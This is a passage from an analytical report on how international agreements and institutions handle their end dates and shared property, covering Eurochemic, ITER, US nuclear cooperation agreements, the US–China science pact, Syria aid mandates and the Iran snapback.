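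They took almost four years to agree on the transfer. A convention with Belgium came into force on 30 October 1978 and provided for a Belgian company to take over the site, according to a 1981 Eurochemic report kept by the Laka Foundation. Eurochemic continued to treat the waste and kept the plant on standby while Belgium decided whether to reopen it. In 1984 Belgoprocess took over the site and Eurochemic's remaining obligations, including dismantling the plant.

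Belgium got less from this than it had hoped. The plant had been attractive partly because Belgium might run it again. But in 1986, two years after the transfer, the government decided to end all reprocessing in the country and moved Belgoprocess to the national radioactive waste agency, according to Belgoprocess' *History milestones*. Belgium was left with the clean-up, which its electricity users later helped to pay for through a levy.

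### Four kinds of property

The difficulty of a closure depends largely on the kind of property involved.

| Kind of property | Example | Who ended up with it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The Coal and Steel Community's €1.6 billion | A research fund | Setting aside enough to pay old debts |
| Hardware that members can divide | KEDO's undelivered reactor parts | The contractor, which paid the liquidation costs | Finding a user for specialized parts |
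| Hardware that is indivisible or hazardous | Eurochemic's plant; the space station | Belgium; the station's parts still belong to the partners | Paying for safe disposal |
| Knowledge | Eurochemic's reprocessing methods | Every member that had learned them | Nobody can take it back |

Money is the easiest property to share, and members can also use it to compensate those who get less of the other property. The Coal and Steel Community had plenty of money when it closed, but KEDO had so little that it had to give its contractor reactor parts instead of money.

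When shared property is hazardous, the members compete to avoid it instead of to keep it. The space station is an extreme case because the partners own its modules but have no one to sell them to. A partner would gain nothing by insisting on its rights to a module, since it would then have to pay to bring the module down.

Knowledge differs from the other three because one member can keep it without depriving another. Scientists from thirteen countries learned reprocessing at Eurochemic, took that knowledge home and kept it after the plant closed. Belgian engineers then used the plant to develop ways of dismantling nuclear facilities, which Belgoprocess' *Eurochemic* calls a "second life" for the plant. But a member that shares a secret cannot get it back when the enterprise ends. It can only limit what the others do with it, as the space station's partners do by marking technical data for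 restricted use. The same would be true of the weights of a shared AI model.

An agreement can also set different rules for facilities and the knowledge produced in them. Under Article 6 of the space station agreement, owning a module does not mean owning the results of experiments inside it. For patent purposes, Article 21 treats an invention made in the Japanese laboratory as made in Japan.

### What the host gains and loses by possession

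North Korea and Belgium both ended up with what had been built on their land. North Korea kept machinery it could use and had little to clean up, because KEDO had never loaded nuclear fuel. Belgium gained a site and an option to restart the plant, but the waste left there was a burden.

Suppose a closed plant contains equipment worth 20 and waste that will cost 50 to clean up. If talks fail and the other members can leave without paying, the host keeps both and loses 30. This puts the host in a weak bargaining position, because any concession must come from members that no longer need the plant. If those members have paid 40 into a clean-up fund before the talks begin, and the host receives the fund whatever the outcome, the host gains 10 if the talks fail.

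A host can also refuse to cooperate, for example by denying export permits for equipment. Belgium had more to lose by refusing than North Korea did, because it was dealing with allies and trading partners whose help it would need again, while North Korea was already isolated. The host's physical control therefore matters most when the members have little else to offer the host or withhold from it.

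The space station has no host country, because no country has territory in orbit. Possession depends on who can reach the station and steer it. This is one reason the American deorbit vehicle and the Russian engines matter more than the register of who owns which module.

### ITER's plan for its own end

The founders of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, tried to settle these questions at the start. Its seven members are Euratom (the European Union's nuclear energy body), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Article 24 of their agreement sets a term of 35 years and reserves the last five, or fewer if France agrees, for shutting the facility down safely. At least eight years before the term ends, the ITER Council must set up a committee to advise on an extension, including what it would cost and how it would affect the shutdown.

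Article 16 of the European Commission's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires the organization to build up a decommissioning fund while the facility operates. After the final experiments, the organization has up to five years to bring the facility into a condition agreed with France, and then hands the facility and the fund over to France. Once France accepts them, the organization has no further liability for the facility unless the two have agreed otherwise. According to the European Commission, the members worked out the cost of each phase and how they would share it while they were preparing the agreement.

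The withdrawal rules support this plan. Euratom, as the host party, cannot withdraw. Any other member can withdraw after the first ten years, but if it leaves during operation, it must still pay its share of decommissioning. France therefore has more protection than Belgium had, because the clean-up money does not depend on negotiations after the machine stops.

France still bears some risk, because decommissioning may cost more than the fund contains, and by then France will have accepted the facility and released the organization from liability. It could refuse the handover until the fund is larger, but the contaminated machine would be on its territory while the members argued. The fund also depends on ITER operating long enough for the members to pay into it.

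Delays have also upset the timetable. The agreement took effect in October 2007, so it will expire in October 2042 and the five-year shutdown should begin in 2037. Under the project's 2024 schedule, research starts in 2034 and the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER was built to test, start in 2039. Without an extension, ITER would have to start shutting down two years before those experiments. The Council can extend the agreement only by unanimous decision, and for no more than ten years in all. It must set up the committee on an extension by October 2034, when the machine may have only just started working.

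## Renewal by silence and renewal by signature: nuclear and scientific cooperation agreements

ITER will have to shut down on schedule unless its members agree unanimously to extend it. Many of the agreements under which the United States exports reactors and nuclear fuel continue if nobody acts. Others, like the science agreement between the United States and China, end unless both governments sign a renewal.

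### What a 123 agreement permits

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies may export reactors, their critical parts and reactor fuel only to partners that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the act sets the conditions for these agreements, so officials call them "123 agreements". They allow trade but don't guarantee it, and each export still needs its own licence.

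Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for Congress, list nine conditions that an agreement must normally meet. For example, the partner promises not to use what it receives for any explosive or military purpose, and to get American approval before enriching the material, reprocessing it or passing it to another country. Enrichment and reprocessing matter most because both can produce material for bombs as well as reactors.

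A 123 agreement is therefore mainly an authorizing agreement. If it lapses, new exports of fuel and reactors stop. The American government also wants the partner's promises about earlier exports to continue, and the act partly provides for this.

### Safeguards that outlast the agreement

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Section 123, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the partner to guarantee safeguards on everything it receives "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement". The duty lasts as long as the material or equipment remains under the partner's jurisdiction or control. It also covers any plutonium the partner produces using fuel or a reactor supplied by the United States.

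None of the other eight conditions has comparable wording. One of them requires a partner without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, but only as a condition of continued American supply, so it has less force once supply stops. Negotiators therefore usually add a survival article, which keeps specified obligations in force after the agreement ends. In the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the articles on safeguards, peaceful use, reprocessing and transfers to other countries "shall continue in effect" while the material remains in the UAE or under its control.

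Suppose a power station in the UAE loads 20 tonnes of American fuel in 2038, and the agreement ends in December 2039 without a successor. The station can no longer buy American fuel, but it can keep using what it has. When the used fuel comes out a few years later, about 1 per cent of it, or 200 kilograms, is plutonium. Much of that plutonium formed after the agreement ended, but safeguards cover it because American fuel produced it. Even in 2060, inspectors can check the fuel, and the UAE needs American consent to reprocess it or send it abroad.

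Article 70 of the Vienna Convention might protect some of these rights anyway, but with the survival article, the parties don't have to argue about which ones.

Washington cannot easily use its consent rights if it does not know where the material is. Rezendes (1996) warned the Senate in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, testimony for Congress's audit office, that American records might not show which European country held American material, or at which plant. European and IAEA inspectors kept their own accounts of the material, but the United States would have had trouble checking whether anyone had moved or reprocessed it without permission.

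### Which agreements continue by themselves

The 26 agreements in Kerr and Nikitin's list deal with the end of the term in four ways.

| At the end of the term | Partners |
|---|---|
| The agreement continues without any action, or has no end date | Australia, Canada, Euratom, India, Japan, Morocco, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, Turkey, Vietnam |
| The parties can agree to extend it | Argentina, Brazil |
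| The parties must start discussing an extension at least two years earlier | Philippines, Singapore |
| It has no renewal clause | China, IAEA, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Norway, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom |

Without a renewal clause, the two sides need a new agreement, which the president must send to Congress with an assessment of its effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. If the agreement meets all nine conditions, it can take effect after 90 days of "continuous session", a count that stops during some long recesses, unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. An agreement that needs two governments' signatures can therefore take effect without a vote of approval in Congress, though the relevant committees must hold hearings first.

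The United States seems to have moved away from automatic renewal. None of the six listed agreements signed since the start of 2016 renews automatically.

### Japan passes the thirty-year mark

Until the mid-1980s, the United States generally decided each request to reprocess American fuel separately. The agreement with Japan, which took effect in July 1988, instead gave consent in advance, according to GAO's letter *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996). Japan could reprocess American fuel at home, send used fuel to Europe for reprocessing and bring the plutonium back. The consent also covered Japanese plants that had not yet been built.

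GAO had advised Congress in 1988 that this blanket consent did not satisfy Section 123. The Senate nevertheless rejected a resolution of disapproval by 53 votes to 30, and the agreement took effect.

Either government could have ended the US-Japan nuclear agreement at its thirty-year mark in July 2018 by giving notice by January, but neither did. The State Department had already said that it did not intend to end or renegotiate the deal, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *US to renew nuclear pact with Japan* (2017). The agreement now continues indefinitely, but either side can end it at any time with six months' notice.

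Renewal by silence let Japan keep its permission to reprocess and its fuel supply. Japan Press Weekly's *Japan-US civil nuclear agreement looks set for extension* (2017) cites a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper that 73 per cent of the enriched uranium fuel for Japan's power stations came from the United States. The newspaper opposed the extension, so it had no reason to exaggerate the agreement's benefits, though the figure also supported its case that Japan depended too much on the Americans.

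The two governments did not settle whether Japan still needed such a broad permission. By 2018 Japan owned about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Few of its reactors that could burn plutonium had restarted after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Senior officials in the Obama administration had expressed misgivings, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *Japan and US to extend civilian nuclear pact* (2018). Because the existing agreement continued, the question did not return to Congress, as it would have under a new agreement.

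Washington still gained some influence over Japan's plutonium stockpile. On the day of the extension, Foreign Minister Taro Kono said Japan had to reduce the stockpile to keep the agreement stable. The Associated Press (2018) judged that the new exit right made Japan's nuclear programme more susceptible to American policy. Two weeks later, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission promised to reduce the stockpile and not let it rise above its 2018 level. But Japan still owned more than 44 tonnes at the end of 2023, so the pressure had stopped the stockpile from growing without shrinking it much. An American threat to end the whole agreement over the remaining plutonium would be hard to believe, since ending it would hurt an ally and American companies would lose a large customer.

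### Euratom: a gap in 1996 and a rollover in 2026

The United States and Euratom have reached the end of one term under each default. The earlier agreement, which ran from 1958 until midnight on 31 December 1995, did not require American consent for reprocessing. In 1978 Congress demanded that all partners accept such a requirement, but Euratom's members saw this as an intrusion into their energy policy. Each year the president waived the requirement so that exports could continue without either side giving way.

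The end date forced them to settle the dispute. A new agreement without consent rights would have needed a presidential exemption and a congressional vote of approval. After what GAO called "arduous negotiations", the United States obtained the rights but gave its consent in advance for the life of the agreement. GAO noted that the words "consent" and "approval" do not appear in the text, which instead provides that listed activities "may proceed". Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, told Congress that the approval for reprocessing could be suspended if a plant no longer met American legal criteria, including those on safeguards and physical protection.

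On 10 May 1995, the European Commission asked the EU's member governments to approve the text, according to CORDIS's *Commission concludes nuclear cooperation agreement with USA*. The parties signed it on 7 November, and the president sent it to Congress on 29 November. The old agreement ended a month later, too soon for the 90-day review to finish. The new agreement took effect on 12 April 1996, leaving a gap of more than three months.

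During the gap, exports of American nuclear material to Euratom stopped, as did shipments of American-origin material from Japan to Europe. Japan still had an agreement with the United States, but it could not send used American fuel to the French and British reprocessing plants because Euratom no longer had one. Japan had sent about 4.7 million kilograms of American-origin nuclear material to Euratom between 1980 and 1994.

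Other trade was less affected. Before the lapse, officials in Brussels expected trade in smaller reactor parts and safety materials to continue, according to India Environment Portal's *Belated resurrection*. American law supports that forecast because it allows licences for some equipment without a 123 agreement and has a separate procedure for sharing reactor technology. Nuclear material already in Europe remained under Euratom and IAEA inspection.

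The direct cost was probably small. American exports of uranium and plutonium to Euratom were worth about $1.1 billion between 1989 and August 1994, or roughly $16 million a month. At that rate the gap held up about $55 million of trade, and power companies could ship much of it earlier or later because they normally stock fuel. The American nuclear industry had warned that European and Japanese customers would turn to other suppliers if the agreement was not renewed at all, but in this case everyone knew that the two sides had already signed a successor.

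The 1995 agreement has an initial term of 30 years and then continues for five years at a time. Either party can end it only when one of these periods runs out, with six months' notice. This is close to what Italy proposed for the NPT in 1967.

The first 30 years ended on 12 April 2026, so a party that wanted to stop had to give notice by October 2025. The agreement appears to have continued automatically. Kerr and Nikitin's guide, updated in September 2026, still lists it as the most recent agreement with Euratom and mentions no termination or replacement. Their table gives April 2026 as the expiry date, but it also gives 2018 for Japan, whose agreement is still in force. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* had already listed "rolling 5-year extensions" for Euratom. Unless it is replaced, the agreement can next end in April 2031.

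Automatic renewal spared Europe an interruption while several eastern members were replacing Russian fuel with fuel from the American company Westinghouse. But it also left old terms unexamined. The agreement treats Euratom as one party, so American material can move between its members without Washington's approval. Euratom had 15 members when the two sides negotiated this rule and now has 27. The newer members may well deserve the same trust, but the renewal did not require anyone in Washington to consider whether they do.

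Euratom has more security than Japan between end dates because the United States cannot simply end their agreement on six months' notice. In return, each side has a regular deadline for deciding whether it is satisfied with the agreement.

### South Korea buys two more years

South Korea's agreement was due to end in March 2014. It wanted advance permission to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, as Japan had. South Korea's power stations were running out of room for used fuel, and it hoped to offer enriched fuel with the reactors it sold abroad. The United States resisted, partly because the two Koreas had both renounced enrichment and reprocessing in 1992. North Korea had broken that promise, but the United States did not want to give it an excuse for doing so.

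In April 2013, with the talks stalled, the two governments announced a two-year extension. The existing term had eleven months left, which gave Congress time to pass the special law the extension required. The governments signed a new agreement in June 2015, and it took effect that November, four months before the extended term would have ended.

South Korea got permission for some early steps in research on used fuel, and a high-level commission through which it could later seek agreement on enrichment and reprocessing, but not the blanket consent that Japan had. The extension prevented a gap, and the new agreement turned an all-or-nothing dispute into a continuing negotiation. That negotiation has since moved in South Korea's favour: in a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. This happened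 about ten years before the new agreement's first term was due to end, so the question was reopened without the pressure of an expiry date.

The 2015 agreement has a 20-year term and then renews automatically. Kerr and Nikitin say the term ends in 2035, while the Department of Energy gives 2040, apparently because it counts a five-year extension.

The two-year extension kept some pressure on the talks, because it needed an act of Congress and neither government could count on another.

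### The US–China science agreement

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the science and technology agreement in January 1979, weeks after their countries agreed to open diplomatic relations. It sets general rules, for example on intellectual property, under which government agencies can make their own arrangements, but it does not fund research. In one well-known project, American and Chinese health officials followed almost 250,000 women in China and found that folic acid pills sharply reduced serious birth defects of the brain and spine.

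The two governments usually renewed the agreement for five years at a time. In 2023, Republican members of the House of Representatives urged the State Department to let it lapse, arguing that China used joint research to strengthen its military. More than a thousand American academics signed a letter defending it. The Biden administration chose to renegotiate the agreement, and extended it for six months in August 2023 and again in February 2024. The talks were unfinished when the second extension ended, and the agreement lapsed on 27 August 2024.

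On 13 December the two governments signed a five-year renewal, backdated to 27 August. According to the State Department, it covers only basic research between government bodies and adds rules on sharing data equally and protecting researchers. It does not support the development of "critical and emerging technologies". The American government's list of those technologies includes artificial intelligence, so AI development is outside the official cooperation. American and Chinese universities never needed the agreement to work together on AI, and it does not forbid them to do so, although export controls and other laws may restrict them.

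There is little evidence that the 108-day lapse itself harmed research. It was too short to have a clear effect on publications, which often appear years after a project begins. The number of papers with both American and Chinese authors had started to fall several years earlier, during the pandemic and American investigations of scientists with links to China. The 1979 text also provided that ending the agreement would not affect the arrangements agencies had made under it.

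The uncertainty may have done more harm than the lapse itself. For sixteen months from August 2023, officials planning joint projects could not know whether their legal framework would last. Supporters also argued that Chinese institutions took the agreement as a sign that their government approved of working with Americans. These harms are plausible, but the evidence is mostly testimony from people who wanted the agreement renewed, and much of it predates the lapse.

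### Stability against scrutiny

| Agreement | Default | Interruption | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Japan, 2018 | Continue | None | Six-month exit right began; the other terms stayed the same |
| US–Euratom, 2026 | Continue | None apparent | Nothing apparent |
| US–Euratom, 1995 | End | 1 January to 12 April 1996 | American consent rights, with consent given in advance |
| US–South Korea, 2014 | End | None, after a two-year extension | Some research permissions and a commission on enrichment and reprocessing |
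| US–China science, 2024 | End | 27 August to 13 December 2024 | Basic research only, with new rules on data and safety |

In these cases, the governments rewrote the terms only when the agreement would otherwise have ended. The end date may not have caused every change, since the United States already wanted different terms from Euratom and China. But it had wanted them from Euratom since 1978 and got them only when the old agreement was running out.

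Automatic renewal suits nuclear trade because a reactor can run for 60 years. If a power company fears losing its fuel whenever an agreement comes up for renewal, it has good reason to buy from Russia or France instead. A lapse would do little to make existing material safer, because the safeguards on it continue either way. It would mainly stop new trade and end much of America's influence over what the partner builds next. The 1996 gap shows that an agreement can lapse even when both governments want to keep it and have already signed its replacement.

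The argument for requiring a signature is that a lot can change in 30 years. When the Senate allowed the Japanese agreement to take effect in 1988, it could not know that an accident would close most of Japan's reactors and leave the country with tonnes of plutonium it could not easily use. When the 30 years ended, the agreement renewed automatically, without another vote. Supporters of automatic renewal can reply that Washington may leave at any time, but leaving over one complaint would put the whole relationship at risk, whereas negotiating a renewal lets a government ask for one better clause.

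Automatic renewal seems the better choice for most nuclear trade, because the surviving safeguards already provide much of the protection that people might want from a deadline. The science agreement is different because it involves a rival, the technologies change quickly, and nobody can take back knowledge that the partners have already shared. Its short term gave the United States a chance to narrow the cooperation, and the drawbacks seem to have been small.

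The agreements with the Philippines and Singapore are a partial compromise because they require talks at least two years before they expire. This makes a last-minute rush less likely, but the agreements still end if the talks fail. A clause that required the same early talks but let the agreement continue in the meantime would better protect against an accidental gap, though it would also make stalling easier for a party satisfied with the existing terms.

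A law of December 2025 requires the secretary of state to try to renew or renegotiate any 123 agreement that will expire within ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *The Public Health and Welfare*. Ukraine's agreement ends on 28 May 2029 and has no renewal clause. Congress would have to receive a successor agreement by 27 February 2029, about five weeks after the next presidential inauguration, to finish a 90-day review in time. The outgoing president could send it earlier, but if Congress adjourned for the last time before completing the review, the new Congress would have to restart the count.

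## Security Council mandates: aid to Syria and sanctions on Iran

One government can block a renewal in the fifteen-member UN Security Council, as it can in a nuclear trade agreement between two governments. A Council resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto.

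When a veto blocks a Security Council resolution, the result is whatever was set to happen without one. For Syria, the UN's permission to deliver aid would end, so Russia could use its veto to stop the aid. For Iran, sanctions that the Council had lifted would return, and a Russian veto could not prevent this.

### Aid across Syria's borders

In July 2014, three years into Syria's civil war, the Council let UN agencies bring aid into opposition-held areas from Turkey, Iraq and Jordan without the Syrian government's consent. It authorized four crossings for 180 days, then renewed the mandate ten times.

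| Date of vote | Length | Crossings | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2014 | 180 days | 4 | 15–0–0 |
| 17 December 2014 | 12 months | 4 | 15–0–0 |
| 22 December 2015 | 12 months | 4 | 15–0–0 |
| 21 December 2016 | 12 months | 4 | 15–0–0 |
| 19 December 2017 | 12 months | 4 | 12–0–3 (Bolivia, China, Russia) |
| 13 December 2018 | 12 months | 4 | 13–0–2 (China, Russia) |
| 10 January 2020 | 6 months | 2 | 11–0–4 (China, Russia, UK, US) |
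| 11 July 2020 | 12 months | 1 | 12–0–3 (China, Dominican Republic, Russia) |
| 9 July 2021 | 6 months, then 6 more after a report | 1 | 15–0–0 |
| 12 July 2022 | 6 months | 1 | 12–0–3 (France, UK, US) |
| 9 January 2023 | 6 months | 1 | 15–0–0 |
| 11 July 2023 | 9 months proposed | 1 | 13–1–1 (Russia vetoed, China abstained) |

Russia and China objected that the mandate violated Syria's sovereignty. They wanted the UN to deliver through government-held territory, which would have given Damascus control over the aid. At first Russia asked for little. Fox News reported that it abstained in December 2017 after the Council requested an independent review of the operation.

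The big cuts to the mandate came in 2020. In December 2019, Russia and China vetoed a proposal from the members drafting the renewal to authorise three crossings for a year. Russia's own draft, with two crossings for six months, also failed. On 10 January, the day the mandate was due to end, the Council adopted the terms Russia had proposed. The United States and Britain disliked the result but abstained, because a veto would have closed all the crossings.

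Russia had leverage because it minded the prospect of the mandate lapsing less than the others did. It did not get everything it wanted each time. In July 2020 the number of crossings fell to one, but the term went back up to a year. Some of the narrowing also reflected the course of the war. The government had retaken the area near the Jordanian border in 2018, so the crossing there had lost most of its purpose. But the closure of the Iraqi crossing was a loss, because the UN had used it to bring medical supplies to the north-east.

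By 2022 only one crossing was left, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, and Council members disagreed about how long to renew the mandate. Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal on 8 July. The mandate expired two days later, and on 12 July the Council accepted six months, with any further extension requiring a new resolution. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, one of the members that had drafted the twelve-month version conceded that the "vast majority" of the Council had wanted twelve months.

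A six-month term also let Russia ask for concessions twice a year instead of once. Every second deadline now fell in January, when people living in tents most needed aid. About 4.1 million people in the north-west relied on the operation, according to Global Issues' *Security Council unanimously agrees to extend Syria cross-border aid lifeline* (2023).

### The failed renewal of July 2023

The last negotiation began much like the earlier ones. Switzerland and Brazil, which were drafting the resolution, proposed a twelve-month renewal, and Russia offered six months. Britain and the United States wanted to add two more border crossings, but Russia and China refused. On 10 July, hours before the mandate expired, the drafters reduced their proposal to nine months.

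The United Arab Emirates had relayed another proposal from Russia and Syria, to renew the mandate for six months and then for three more if the Syrian government consented in writing. The drafters left it out because they thought most members would reject it. It would also have made the last three months depend on Syria's consent, when the purpose of the mandate was to let the UN deliver aid without it.

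Russia vetoed the nine-month draft on 11 July, and its own six-month draft got two votes. The proposed extensions differed by only three months, but Russia also wanted a report on the effect of Western sanctions.

*In Hindsight* (2023), by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, notes that this was Russia's fifth veto on the subject since 2019 and that the earlier ones had worked as negotiating moves. Keeping Bab al-Hawa open had seemed to suit both Russia and Syria. But after an earthquake in February, Damascus agreed to open two other crossings from Turkey, for three months at a time, which showed that aid could arrive without a Council mandate. Russia could therefore end the mandate without taking the blame for ending the aid.

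Two days after the veto, Syria gave the UN permission to use Bab al-Hawa for six months, on condition that the UN not communicate with groups that Syria called terrorist and that the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise distribution. The UN's humanitarian office objected that its staff had to talk to whoever controlled the area, and that neither organization was present in the north-west. The two sides reached an agreement in August, and UN convoys began using the crossing again on 19 September, ten weeks after the mandate lapsed.

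So aid continued, but the Syrian government, whose conduct had made the mandate necessary, now decided every six months whether to allow it. This arrangement lasted until December 2024, when rebels from the north-west overthrew the government.

Members also disagreed about which duties were still in force. Russia argued that the lapse ended everything in the earlier resolutions, including the Secretary-General's regular reports on aid. Others replied that only the permission to cross the border had an end date. The UN body that checked the trucks at Bab al-Hawa had clearly lost its mandate. This worried donors, who had relied on it to show that nobody was diverting the aid.

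### How Resolution 2231 turned the veto around

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (the five permanent members and Germany) to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal's formal name is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which ended six earlier resolutions on Iran but allowed for their return. This was the snapback, a rule under which earlier sanctions return unless there is a decision to keep them lifted. It worked in four steps:

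1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another participant is guilty of "significant non-performance".
2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to *keep the sanctions lifted*. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president has to.
3. If the Council adopts that resolution, nothing changes.
4. If it does not, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

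Normally a government that wanted sanctions would have proposed them, and Russia or China could have vetoed the proposal. Under Resolution 2231, the proposal was to continue sanctions relief, so the United States, Britain or France could veto it. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto", according to Sievers and Daws (2021), on the website that updates their handbook, *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. They add that the sanctions would also return if the resolution received fewer than nine votes, even without a veto.

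| | Aid to Syria | Sanctions on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Continuing the aid mandate | Continuing the sanctions relief |
| If the resolution fails | The mandate ends | The old sanctions return |
| Who benefits from a deadlock | Those who oppose the mandate | Those who want sanctions |

Only participants in the deal had the right to complain. The United States left the deal in May 2018 but claimed in August 2020 that it could still use the snapback. Nearly every other member of the Council disagreed. When the United States declared the sanctions restored that September, almost no other government acted on the announcement. The procedure formally required no majority, but in practice it depended on other governments accepting that it had been properly started.

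### A power with an expiry date

Resolution 2231 was due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption. The right to trigger snapback would end with it. After that, anyone who wanted UN sanctions on Iran would have had to propose a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

The procedure took 30 days, so the three European participants (Britain, France and Germany) had to give notice by about mid-September. They also had reason to act earlier because Russia was due to preside over the Council in October.

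Iran had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021. It had since enriched uranium to 60 per cent, against a limit of 3.67, and its total stockpile was nearly 50 times the permitted size, according to the IAEA findings in the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). Despite these breaches, the Europeans had held back for years, partly because restoring the sanctions would have ended the deal. Although Iran could break the limits one at a time, the Europeans could respond only by bringing back all six resolutions together, and they could do that only once.

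Because of the end date, the Europeans had to use their power to restore UN sanctions, get it extended or lose it. They offered to support extending Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned seriously to negotiations. Iran was unwilling to meet these conditions. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear facilities in June, and it had suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

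### August to October 2025

The three governments notified the Council on 28 August. On 9 September, before the notice period ended, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on resuming inspections. Russia said the agreement covered all of Iran's nuclear facilities, including the bombed ones. The Europeans wanted to see it carried out.

On 19 September the Council voted on the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it, while nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The drafters had built the procedure around the veto in 2015, but the resolution failed without a veto because it was five votes short of the nine it needed.

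Russia and China then proposed moving the October end date to 18 April 2026, which would have kept the sanctions lifted in the meantime. Their draft failed on 26 September by the same margin, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. France said Iran had not met even minimal demands, such as revealing the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Slovenia objected that the draft set no precise conditions for Iran to meet during the extra six months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

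The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27–28 September, when it was still the evening of the 27th in New York, so both dates appear in official documents.

On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China told the Secretary-General that every provision of Resolution 2231 had ended, and with it the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. In their view there had been no snapback, so the sanctions would stay lifted.

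### Was the snapback valid?

Iran and its supporters had two main objections. One was that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and so could not complain about Iran's breaches. International law gives some support to the idea that a state should not benefit from another's breach while committing its own. But Resolution 2231 required only that a complaining state believe there was significant non-performance, whether or not that state had kept its own commitments.

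The more serious objection was that the Europeans had not first completed the deal's dispute procedure, which took about 35 days. The Europeans said they had started it in January 2020. Russia replied that the participants had never agreed that it had begun, and Iran said that nobody had completed it. The time limits had been left open in 2020 to allow for talks. If the Europeans had needed to start again on 28 August, the 35 days and the further 30 would have ended on 1 November, two weeks too late.

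The October claim depends on these earlier ones. Under Resolution 2231, a valid snapback also cancelled the paragraph that set its end date. If the sanctions lawfully returned in September, the resolution no longer had an end date in October.

The Europeans seem to have the stronger case on the text, and the UN Secretariat acted on their reading by restoring the sanctions list. But no court has ruled on the dispute, and two permanent members treat the sanctions as if they did not exist.

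### Sanctions without a referee

The snapback automatically restored the bans, but not the committee of Council members that oversees the sanctions or the panel of experts meant to investigate violations. Restoring those two bodies required decisions that Russia and China could block.

The Iran sanctions committee did not meet in its first year, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It had no chair in 2026 because Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees. In April the Secretariat proposed eight experts for the panel, and Russia and China rejected them all.

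Unlike the sanctions, the panel's mandate had an end date and needed a vote to continue, so a veto could block its renewal. On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed another year. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, 2026).

The drafters in 2015 could have prevented some of this. Sievers and Daws describe a practice in a few sanctions committees called "negative consensus", in which a decision takes effect unless every member rejects it. Under a similar rule for appointing experts and renewing their mandate, two members could not have blocked the panel, though they could still have refused to enforce the sanctions.

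Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member, with or without a panel. In November 2026 the G7 promised to keep applying them, according to Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026). But these governments and their allies were already the least likely to sell Iran weapons. The sanctions restrict trade in arms, missiles and nuclear technology. Russia and China could supply all three, and they do not accept the sanctions.

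### What happened to the inspections

The timing does not neatly fit critics' warnings that the snapback would drive Iran away from the IAEA. Iran had suspended cooperation in July, after the June strikes and several weeks before the European notification. The threat of sanctions may even have helped produce the Cairo agreement. After the sanctions returned, inspectors went back to many of the sites the strikes had not damaged, as IAEA (2025) reported to the agency's governing board that November.

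The inspectors still could not visit the damaged sites or account for the enriched uranium. On 20 November the board demanded full cooperation, and Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement over. This suggests pressure reduced Iran's cooperation somewhat, though it is hard to separate the effects of the sanctions, the board's demand and the bombing.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June an interim deal between Washington and Tehran raised hopes that inspectors would return, but fighting soon resumed. In September the IAEA's board voted 23–3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in twenty years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that in October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking for access to key sites.

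Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran* reports a joint statement in November by Russia, China and Iran. It said inspections could fully resume only once hostilities had ended, all threats of new attacks had gone and Iran had guarantees against further attacks. These conditions concern war, not sanctions, so the military strikes look like the larger cause of the breakdown and the snapback at most a smaller one.

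The procedure let the Europeans restore sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, but by using it they gave up their main threat. Lifting the sanctions again would take an ordinary resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto, so Iran would now have to satisfy all three before the Council could offer it any relief.

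## Intelsat's interim agreement, 1964 to 1973

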